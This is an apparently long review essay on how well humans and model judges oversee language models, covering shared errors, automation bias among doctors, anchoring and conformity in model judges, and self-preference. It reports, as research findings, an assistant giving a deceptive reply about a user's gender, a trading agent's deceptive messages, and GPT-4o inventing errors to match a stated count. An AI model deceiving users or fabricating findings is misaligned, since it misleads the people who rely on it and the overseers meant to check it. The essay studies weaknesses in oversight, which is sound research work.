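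Anagrams can be hard to solve but are easy to check, because anyone can see whether "acknowledgements" uses the right letters. But to check whether a model has named the largest city within 98 km of Altea, a reviewer needs to know the geography, and the less she knows, the harder the question seems. Errors are therefore often hardest for her to spot on the questions where she has most reason to doubt the model's answer.

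A reviewer's doubt may also be too weak to justify rejecting the answer. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones. If she can't check the answers and must accept or reject each one, she should accept them all, because the model is right 60% of the time even on hard questions. Knowing the error rates helps only if she can handle the hard questions differently, such as by looking up the answers or giving the work to a person. Where the model is wrong more than half the time, she should reject its answers by default. Zhou and colleagues interpret their participants' behaviour as over-reliance.

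### Error patterns that people can learn

A reviewer who works with one model for months might learn its weaknesses, whether or not they resemble her own. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied which patterns of error people can learn. Participants inspected objects on a simulated assembly line with help from an AI called Marvin. For each object, they could accept Marvin's verdict, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or have the answer computed, which earned and lost them nothing. They couldn't judge the objects themselves, so they made money only by learning when Marvin failed.

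In one version, Marvin was wrong only about small circles. One participant first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and worked out the full rule only after about 45 rounds. People did worse when the rule had two parts, such as "red squares or small circles", and when the objects had more features.

Rules with exceptions were even harder. Participants still improved with practice when Marvin was wrong on 70% or 85% of the objects covered by the rule and never on the others. But when it was wrong on 85% of those objects and 15% of the others, the share of participants who made the best choice stayed near 50%.

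The payments may explain part of this failure. When Marvin erred in 15% of cases outside the rule, accepting its verdict in one of those cases earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it made no such errors. Participants therefore had less reason to learn the rule, and a cautious person might sensibly have computed everything.

Language models often have fuzzy boundaries of this kind. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested instructions about how many words to write. GPT-5 followed them 96% of the time, but its score fell to 88% when it had to succeed on all ten prompts in a closely related set. If its failures had been independent, the second score would have been about 66% (0.96¹⁰), so the failures do cluster, but some similar prompts still get different results.

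*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI agent that is good at one task to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against this, and only partly learn its particular strengths and weaknesses.

Some human-like errors follow rules that a reviewer already knows. The rule that estimates follow irrelevant numbers in the prompt, for example, is as simple as any in Marvin's factory. Marvin's users found out after every round whether they had chosen well, but a manager who accepts an anchored budget may never find out, so she would need to know the rule beforehand. Bansal and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that an update can make an AI more accurate and still hurt the team's performance if it introduces errors where users had learned to trust the AI.

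### The bias blind spot

People notice bias in others more readily than in themselves, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. *Humans’ Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance* reports that it extends to social, cognitive and behavioural biases, begins in childhood and appears across cultures, including among people making decisions in medicine and law. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) tested one possible explanation, that people rely more on introspection when they judge themselves than when they judge others. Someone who introspects to check whether an anchor influenced her estimate will probably find only her reasons for choosing the number.

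A reviewer checking a model's work is judging an answer they didn't write, so the blind spot might not apply. The most direct evidence comes from *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, which found that people spot their own biases more readily in an algorithm's decisions than in their own. Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* adds that the effect persisted when participants could earn a bonus for matching another person's judgement of the same decisions. Participants were also more likely to see the influence of race in the algorithm's decisions than in their own, but no more likely to see the influence of legitimate factors such as star ratings, so they were not simply more willing to believe that any factor had influenced the algorithm.

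This supports the optimistic view on an important point, since people can recognise a bias they share when it appears in a machine. But participants saw bias in the algorithms about as well as in other people, so bias in an algorithm was easier to see only than bias in themselves. The algorithms were not language models, and the researchers asked participants to look for social biases, which are easier to notice than an anchored estimate.

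People who aren't looking for a bias may miss it. In a hiring experiment, *Michael is better than Mehmet*, participants received advice from a biased system. Those who didn't notice the bias edited its scores much as they would have edited scores from a system that made random mistakes. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, but the two had shifted their answers equally. A reviewer may adopt a model's bias without noticing, even if she can see the bias in the model.

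### Comparing human-like errors with other errors

People tend to expect language models to behave like humans. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on a person's behalf in a series of decision problems. Their average predictions were much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's actual choices.

To test the optimistic view directly, researchers would have to ask people to predict a model's errors and see whether they do better when the errors are human-like. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) came close to this in experiments with 901 people, reported in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*. They built artificial decision aids for guessing people's ages, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters wanted to meet again. Some aids made mistakes on the cases people found hardest,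 some on the easiest cases, and some at random. All three kinds had the same overall accuracy.

After 25 practice cases with feedback, participants rated the aids with human-like errors as more predictable, useful and accurate than the others. They were also more willing to take those aids' advice when it contradicted their own answer. But those aids were no more accurate than the others, so participants could also have been wrong in rating them more predictable.

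Anthis and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 577 people and a tool that drew diagrams. They varied how many errors the tool made and whether the errors fell on the simplest diagrams, where a person would rarely fail, or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new tasks, where each success earned 50 cents. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error in ten and 21 cents after five. They averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. Bids measure willingness to rely on a tool, so this experiment doesn't show which errors people could predict better either.

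No published study appears to have made this comparison using a current language model's errors. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI error. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* identified everyday problems on which people and models make the same mistakes, but didn't test whether people could predict them.

The models that Kraishan tested would suit such an experiment because they followed anchors as people do but reacted to framing in the opposite direction. Participants could read pairs of prompts that differ only in an anchor or a frame and predict how each model's answer would change. If participants rely on what they know about people, they should predict the anchoring effects well and get the framing effects backwards.

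## What happens when people review or decide with a model's help

A reviewer who can't predict a model's errors may still catch them when she sees them. Shi and colleagues tested this with 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items from safety-related tasks. Depending on the task, raters judged whether an AI system's last message was deceptive, decided whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe instruction, or checked facts. Every item had a reference answer, so the researchers could count how often raters corrected a model and how often they shared its mistake.

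### How many errors people could correct

Three people answered each item without help, and their most common answer was right on 62.5% of items. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%.

Shi and colleagues define the opportunity, Ω, as the share of items on which the human answer is right and the model's is wrong. The risk, R, is the share on which the model is right and the human answer is wrong. Someone who always picked the right answer when either source had it would reach an accuracy of

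ceiling = P(model right) + Ω

For Sonnet, Ω was 12.7%, which gives a ceiling of 78.0%, and R was 15.5%. Perfect selection beats the better of the two sources by the smaller of Ω and R, so here it would add 12.7 percentage points.

The human answer and Sonnet's were both wrong on 22.0% of items. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13.0%, and people could have corrected Sonnet on 21.7% (Ω). Because the errors were correlated (φ of about 0.4), people could correct Sonnet on roughly two-fifths fewer items than that.

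People were most useful on certain kinds of cases. On robot tasks that spelled out the objects and actions, they correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that they accepted. In a set of reports from an AI trading agent, people correctly judged 31 honest messages that Sonnet called deceptive, but they missed four deceptive messages that Sonnet caught.

### What a model's help did to these corrections

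Other raters answered the same items with help from a model. In one method, Sonnet gave up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. The raters saw them in random order and didn't know which one Sonnet preferred. In the other method, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. The rater could edit those answers and had to fill in the rest. Gemini then either split the task further or combined the answers for the rater to review.

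| Help | Human accuracy, all items | When the model was wrong | When the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed because gains on the items the model got right offset losses on the items it got wrong. But an overseer's job is to correct the model's errors, and the raters did much worse on those items. The figures imply that Ω fell from 12.7% to about 7% with candidate answers, and from 13.2% to about 8% with subtasks. A developer who measured only overall accuracy would have concluded that the subtasks helped.

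In one example, a user asked an AI assistant which statement about eating disorders matched their demographic group, and its answer assumed that the user was male. When the user asked about this, the assistant replied that it had no information about their gender. All three unassisted raters correctly judged the reply deceptive, but two of the three raters who saw candidate answers judged it honest. The reason for judging it honest was a flat assertion that the reply was truthful, while the reason for judging it deceptive began "one could argue".

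On the deception items, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time. These were yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would have done better. The raters couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so either the reasons persuaded them or they already leaned towards the same mistake.

When the task was split into subtasks, raters often had little left to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the rater to answer.

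These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues recruited the raters for each condition in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. Only 11 people gave the unassisted answers on the robot tasks, so a few careful people could have affected the result. Each method also used a different model, so the results can't show which method is worse. Some of the harm arose because the models giving help on two factual datasets had no web search, while the models tested alone did. Still, both methods showed large losses where the model was wrong and gains where it was right, as we would expect if people moved towards the model's answers.

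### When combining judgements gains accuracy

A system can also collect the person's and the model's answers separately and then combine them. The aim is complementarity, meaning a combined judgement more accurate than either source alone. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, developed a method that uses both the answers and the confidence attached to them. They tested it on distorted pictures of animals and everyday objects, with image classifiers rather than language models. People rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and the classifiers gave a continuous score. OpenGov Asia reports that the method achieved complementarity and was also more accurate than pairs of people and pairs of classifiers.

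*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) describes two conditions under which combining human and machine judgments improves decisions. Confidence has to track accuracy, and the person and the machine have to make different errors.

Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and a reviewer is 80% sure of A while a model is 60% sure of B. If both confidence levels are accurate and the reviewer's and model's errors are independent, the reviewer's odds for A are 4 to 1 and the model's odds for B are 1.5 to 1. The combined odds for A are 4 / 1.5 ≈ 2.7 to 1, or 73%. If both had chosen A, the odds would be 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1, or 86%. But if the model had only learned to copy the reviewer's judgements, its agreement would leave the probability at 80%.

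*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* similarly distinguishes what a model's advice adds to a person's knowledge from how well the person uses it. One way to misuse advice is correlation neglect, or treating overlapping evidence as independent. In one example, a reviewer who did this would be 86% sure when she should be 80% sure.

Shi and colleagues tried a simpler way to combine human and model answers called routing, in which a rule picks one of the two for each item. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, and human and model source. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the more accurate source alone.

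The main obstacle was that confidence only partly separated right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 68% for Gemini's confidence and 64% for agreement among the three raters. Sonnet also gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 unsafe robot tasks, so a rule based on consistency chose its answer over those of people who were right. One rule chose Gemini's answer every time and missed all 418 available human corrections.

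The researchers also had GPT-5.4-mini read each question and decide who should answer it, using patterns of human strengths from an earlier study. This did no better on average than always using the model or always using people, which suggests those patterns don't carry over easily to new tasks.

### Biased people with biased advisers

Shi and colleagues measured shared errors without asking whether any particular bias caused them. Glickman and Sharot addressed that question in a study of feedback loops between people and AI systems that were not language models. In these loops, a system learns a slight bias from people and exaggerates it, and people who then use the system become more biased themselves. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as evidence that biases can grow in this way when people judge emotions, motion and social questions.

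von Felten and colleagues ran their own experiment on base-rate neglect. Online, 46 participants decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, based on ten symptoms that don't clearly point to one disease. Colds are by far the most common, so a person who chose each disease equally often would be ignoring the base rates. Participants gave a first answer, saw a computer's advice and could then change their answer.

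Each participant used two versions of the adviser, both simple disease classifiers. The researchers trained one on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases, which made it prone to suggest dengue. With the skewed adviser, participants were worse at judging when to rely on the advice, and the adviser's bias and the participants' base-rate neglect reinforced each other. The balanced adviser reduced base-rate neglect.

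Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that a known human bias and a machine bias compound. However, the machine had a different bias from the people, a lean towards dengue that came from its training data and happened to push them further towards their own mistake. The experiment was also small, and the researchers decided to analyse changes over repeated trials only after registering their plan.

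### Doctors given wrong advice

Automation bias can make a person give up a correct judgement because a machine's advice contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. They can test for it by planting errors in a machine's advice, because people are unlikely to make many of those errors on their own.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the model.

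Despite their training, doctors who received recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the three altered cases accounted for the whole gap, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average.

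Every group in the trial had a model's help, so the trial can't show that flawed advice was worse than no advice. In the cases with planted errors, doctors received bad advice and also went without good advice.

Other studies found similar effects with systems that were not language models. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

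*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Visual explanations of the advice, which could have revealed the bias, did not remove the effect.

### Programmers working with a model

Doctors in these trials judged prepared cases, but *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Zhou, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) observed 14 developers working on their own projects for an hour while thinking aloud. The researchers recorded 2,013 actions, 808 of which involved a language model, and labelled each action for signs of cognitive bias.

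Researchers classed 48.8% of developers' actions as biased. The paper's introduction gives 56.4% as the rate of bias in actions involving a model, but the abstract gives it as the share of biased actions that involved one. The most common biases in work with a model were "instant gratification" (19.3%) and "suggester preference" (12.6%). Fixation biases accounted for the largest share of work that developers later had to undo.

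The study shows where people reviewing code might go wrong in practice, but it can't show that models cause more bias, because the developers chose when to use a model and may have used one on harder parts of the work. The researchers also inferred biases from behaviour, often without a correct answer to compare with, so some decisions they counted as biased may have been sensible, such as quickly accepting suggested code when a test would soon reveal any problem.

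### Wording and citations that persuade

The wording of advice can change how people respond to it. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, looked for cases where a model's wording led people to give up a right answer. They asked 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience to answer questions from US medical licensing exams, read an analysis by one of eight models, and then keep or change their answers.

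Participants' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. On average across models, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one in 2.8% of trials. The rate was zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.4% for GPT-5.1 and 6.6% for one small open model. These rates include trials in which the participant started with a wrong answer. Among participants who started with the right answer, 10.3% switched to a wrong one when the model was wrong, and 5.6% did so even when the model was right.

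Adopting the model's own mistaken answer can't explain the 5.6%. One participant correctly decided that a patient with earwax and good hearing had no other health issue, but switched after the analysis mentioned that the wax might be contributing to "undiagnosed hearing loss". Cheng, Chan and colleagues interpret this as loss aversion, because the analysis drew attention to a possible harm. In other cases, participants seized on a phrase in the analysis, which the researchers compare to anchoring.

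However, participants explained their changes only after learning the correct answers, so they may have looked for something to blame. Some people also change their minds for no good reason when offered a second chance, and the study had no group that reconsidered without reading an analysis. In 58.9% of the explanations the researchers coded, participants called the AI a reliable or expert source, which is closer to deference than to being swayed by particular words.

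A clean test would give people the same facts and verdict in different words. Cheng, Chan and colleagues compared different wordings of the same information, but they used language models, not people, as the decision-makers.

Citations can also persuade people. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites them in its answers. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, then showed them CORA's answers and sources. The physicians rated whether each source supported CORA's answer and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

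The researchers measured reliance with two rates. When a doctor was wrong and CORA was right, she adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. When she was right and CORA was wrong, she kept her own answer 64.6% of the time. Both rates depended heavily on the citations:

| Doctor's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's right answer | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |
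| None supports CORA | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Doctors generally had good reason to trust supported answers, because CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters saw a supporting citation, compared with 65.8% of the others. But supporting citations also misled doctors when CORA was wrong. The researchers didn't assign good or bad citations at random, so the direction of cause is uncertain. A doctor who already found the answer convincing might have read its sources more generously, although doctors were told to judge the sources separately from the answer.

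### Separating three causes of joint error

A person and a model can end up with the same wrong answer for three reasons. The person may already have been prone to the error, she may have deferred to the model, or its wording may have persuaded her. The remedies differ, so hiding the model's verdict would reduce deference but would not help a reviewer who makes the same mistake on her own.

Both reliance rates that Chanda and colleagues used leave out cases where the person and the model were independently wrong from the start, because the person then has no correct answer to keep or adopt. A study could therefore report perfect reliance even if many shared errors went uncaught.

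By Chanda and colleagues' counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions. In 44 of these, the doctor had already been wrong before seeing CORA's answer and stayed wrong afterwards. In the other 48, the doctor had been right at first but switched to a wrong answer in 17. So 61 of the 92 decisions ended up wrong, and in 44 of those (72%) the doctor had made the error without CORA's influence.

The figures from Shi and colleagues show a similar split. Without Sonnet's answers, raters were wrong on 37.5% of all items, but on 63.3% of the items Sonnet got wrong. Among raters who saw candidate answers from Sonnet, the second figure was 79.4%. If the groups of raters were comparable, about four-fifths of the errors that raters missed with Sonnet's answers would have got through without them too.

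In both studies, pre-existing overlap between people's and models' errors accounted for more uncaught errors than deference and persuasion did. This supports the view that shared errors are a serious problem for oversight, but it doesn't show that shared biases cause them. A person and a model can both fail on a question that is hard for everyone, but for unrelated reasons. Some reference answers may also be wrong, since Shi and colleagues required them to be only at least 90% accurate. If the person and the model both answer a mislabelled item correctly, it counts as a joint error.

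To identify shared bias, researchers would need to vary a biasing detail, such as an anchor, and test whether it leads people and models to make errors on the same items. None of these studies did that with a language model.

### Recording one's own answer first

Cognitive forcing is meant to protect a reviewer's independence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes it as making people commit to their own prediction before they see the machine's. This gives the reviewer something to compare with the advice. It also leaves a record, so an organisation can see which answers changed and whether they were right.

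The trial evidence on cognitive forcing is mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), in one-off decisions it has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The doctors who used CORA also answered first, but when CORA was wrong, they still gave up 17 of their 48 right answers.

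Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, varied whether 70 US doctors saw a diagnosis from a customised version of GPT-4 before or after giving their own. The doctors who answered first used ordinary reference works, then saw the model's analysis and a comparison of it with their own, and could revise their answers.

Doctors who answered before seeing the model's analysis scored 75% at first and 82% after seeing it. Those who saw the model's answer first scored 85%. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the model's answer first did significantly better, by 8.9%.

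Answering first may still be useful for oversight. The model scored close to 90% alone, so following it was usually the right choice. The trial had no planted errors. A procedure that helps people resist bad advice may also make them slower to accept good advice. To measure this trade-off, researchers would have to randomise both whether people answer before seeing the advice and whether the advice is correct.

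The trial's procedure also had a flaw, because doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the model along with the case. According to the preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the researchers had told the model to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answer. Yet in a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had seen them, compared with 3% when it hadn't. Some of the agreement doctors saw was probably the model repeating their own views, so the doctor's recorded answer should stay hidden from the model too.

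### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Another option is to give reviewers the material behind an answer but not the answer. Shi and colleagues cite work by Jain and colleagues on fact-checking, in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the model's verdict. Reviewers then draw their own conclusions, but the model still chooses what they read, and it may miss evidence against the answer it favours, as Xiao and Yu's search agents did.

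*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a proposal called "Evaluative AI", which would give evidence for and against each possible answer instead of recommending one. Shi and colleagues tested a partly similar setup, in which raters saw a reason for each candidate answer but didn't know which answer the model preferred. The raters still did badly on the model's errors. Presenting several options may not help much if the same model writes a stronger case for the wrong one.

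Explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* reports on five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task. In work cited by *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, answers that listed their sources were also associated with less over-reliance on a question-answering task. The CORA results suggest that reviewers also need to check whether a source establishes the answer or only seems to fit it.

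An organisation can also look for signs of over-reliance in how its reviewers work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study in which 77 people used a language model that the researchers had supplied with plausible false information. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs, didn't read the task carefully, and accepted false statements even after hesitating over them. Their hesitation suggests that some reviewers notice a problem but don't act on it. Time alone is a poor sign of careful review, because Shi and colleagues' raters spent much longer on some tasks when they had help, but their accuracy on those tasks didn't consistently improve.

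These procedures do little about errors the reviewer would have made unaided. To avoid those, she needs information that she lacks and that the model's first answer didn't include. An early experiment suggests that questioning a model can sometimes produce it. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat with an unreliable assistant while they answered specialist exam questions or questions about a long story they had no time to read. Participants could ask for its reasoning, check whether its answers were consistent and request several attempts. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

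That result comes from four people on each task, after the researchers excluded one person from each group who did better than the model without its help. Later trials with doctors have been less encouraging. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* found no significant benefit from access to a language model among 50 physicians. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed trials comparing clinicians, models and the two together, and found that the combination did not consistently beat the model alone.

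## What happens when models review other models

People can't read everything models write, so developers often use models as judges to check it. These judges grade test answers, filter training text, supply rewards during training and monitor AI systems in use. They are cheap, fast and plentiful, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) note in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. But a judge is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the model it checks.

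A model judge doesn't get tired, but it has learned from much the same text as the model it reviews, so it may share that model's biases. When the judge replaces human raters as the source of the training reward, training doesn't correct the errors the judge misses.

### Early tests of judges

In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) had 16 models answer 50 questions and then compare each other's answers in pairs. They tested for six biases and classified about 40% of the comparisons as biased.

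One study tested whether judges follow a majority by adding a made-up statistic to the prompt, such as "85% believe that System Star is better". A judge choosing at random would have scored 25% for following the majority. ChatGPT scored 86% and Vicuna, a small open model, 81%, compared with 47% for people. GPT-4 scored zero, which is below the chance level, so it may have reacted against the statistic instead of ignoring it.

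Koo and colleagues conclude that models show these biases more strongly than people do, but they directly compared only Vicuna with people. All 16 models in the study are long out of date.

### Judges that see an earlier score

Work often goes through several rounds of review, and a judge may see the score from the previous round. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether seeing that score affects the new one. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was a pass. In one version, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. In another, it also called the text a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark. They collected 185,271 valid ratings.

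| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The fall in score was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3.1 8B.

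Only part of this looks like human anchoring. When GPT-4.1 graded one summary, its score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, as anchoring predicts. A warning to disregard earlier scores removed this link, but GPT-4.1 still scored the summary 0.46 lower than when it saw no earlier score. The rest of the effect may come from being told that the work had failed before. A person grading a resubmission might react the same way, and the judges weren't told that the score was random. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63.

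Kapetanovic and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 recheck labels from a system that screens marketing messages. Of 222 messages that an older model had labelled wrongly, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did. If people respond as GPT-4.1 did, a second reviewer who sees the first one's verdict may miss about half the errors she would otherwise have corrected. On another 219 messages, seeing a wrong label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. The warning did help here, and with it accuracy was 74.4% whether or not GPT-4.1 saw the wrong label.

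### Judges told how many errors to find

In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages, each with between three and seven known errors. The prompt stated an error count that was either two too high or two too low. When the stated count was four higher, the counts reported by four GPT and Claude models rose by 3.3 to 3.7. The counts from two Gemini models barely changed, but they were too low whatever the prompt said.

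GPT-4o found only one of the four errors in a passage when it wasn't told how many there were. When told there were six, it reported the same error and invented five more, including four spaces that weren't in the passage.

Yang points out that the models may have been following instructions, since the prompt said the text had "exactly" that many errors. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of anchoring, but much better evidence that an overseer shouldn't tell a judge how many errors to expect, or trust a judge because its count is right. In a follow-up with 83 passages, stating the true number of errors raised the score for counting them by 0.22 on average, but the score for correcting the right ones by only 0.04.

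### Judges that follow other reviewers

In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six open models decide whether items such as user questions were safe. Each model judged an item alone, then again after reading invented verdicts from six other reviewers. In a control condition, the reviewers abstained. The table shows how often harmless items were wrongly flagged.

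| What the models saw | Average model | Majority vote of all six |
|---|---|---|
| Item alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six reviewers abstaining | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six reviewers calling it unsafe | 87.5% | 100% |

Majority voting made things worse here, although it normally removes some individual mistakes. When most of the voters are likely to be wrong, a majority vote is wrong more often than the individual voters are. All six models correctly judged a question about gutting a fish to be safe, then changed their verdicts after reading the messages.

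This resembles the conformity that Asch found in people, but it was much stronger in one direction. The models switched to "unsafe" 75% of the time when the others favoured it, and to "safe" only 17% of the time. Conformity alone wouldn't produce such a large gap. The models were small and fairly old, and commercial models varied widely in a smaller test.

### Preference for a model's own answers

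Language models acting as judges often rate their own answers above those of other models, even when the answers are anonymous. People can also favor their own work, but they usually know which work is theirs.

Some of a model's apparent preference for its own answers comes from poor judgment. A model that answers a question wrongly probably doesn't understand it well, so it may also judge other answers to it poorly. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, it had no special preference for its own. In one set of reading questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answer over a correct one 33.5% of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers even more often. Only about half of the findings from the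 earlier experiments they repeated stayed statistically significant.

Models still favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked eight answers to medical questions. On average, each judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. This wasn't explained by the answer's quality, its position, or whether the judge was told who wrote it. A judge may agree with its own answer for the same reason a doctor would probably agree with her own diagnosis if she read it without a name attached. If so, it should also favour other models that think as it does.

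### Judges that favour similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They first needed a measure of similarity that accuracy alone wouldn't inflate, because two very accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. κ is 0 if the models agree only that often and 1 if they always agree.

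Suppose two models give the same answer to 90% of a set of four-option questions. If each is right 90% of the time, they would both be right on 81% of questions by chance and choose the same wrong option on another 0.3%. Chance agreement is therefore 81.3%, and κ is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813) ≈ 0.46. If each is right only 50% of the time, chance agreement is 33%, and the same 90% agreement gives a κ of 0.85. κ is higher for the less accurate models because they must be choosing many of the same wrong answers.

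The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice. Unlike φ, it also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Nine models judged answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After adjusting for the accuracy of the models being marked, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Using a different model as the judge therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral review.

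Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models of differing ability. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty didn't seem to explain much of this, and the trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. However, these are only correlations, and the models are now old. To show that similarity causes favouritism, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

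### How much a panel of judges adds

Developers sometimes combine several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much nine models from seven families added to each other. The task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

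effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel was no better than its best member, and having the judges reason before answering made their errors more alike.

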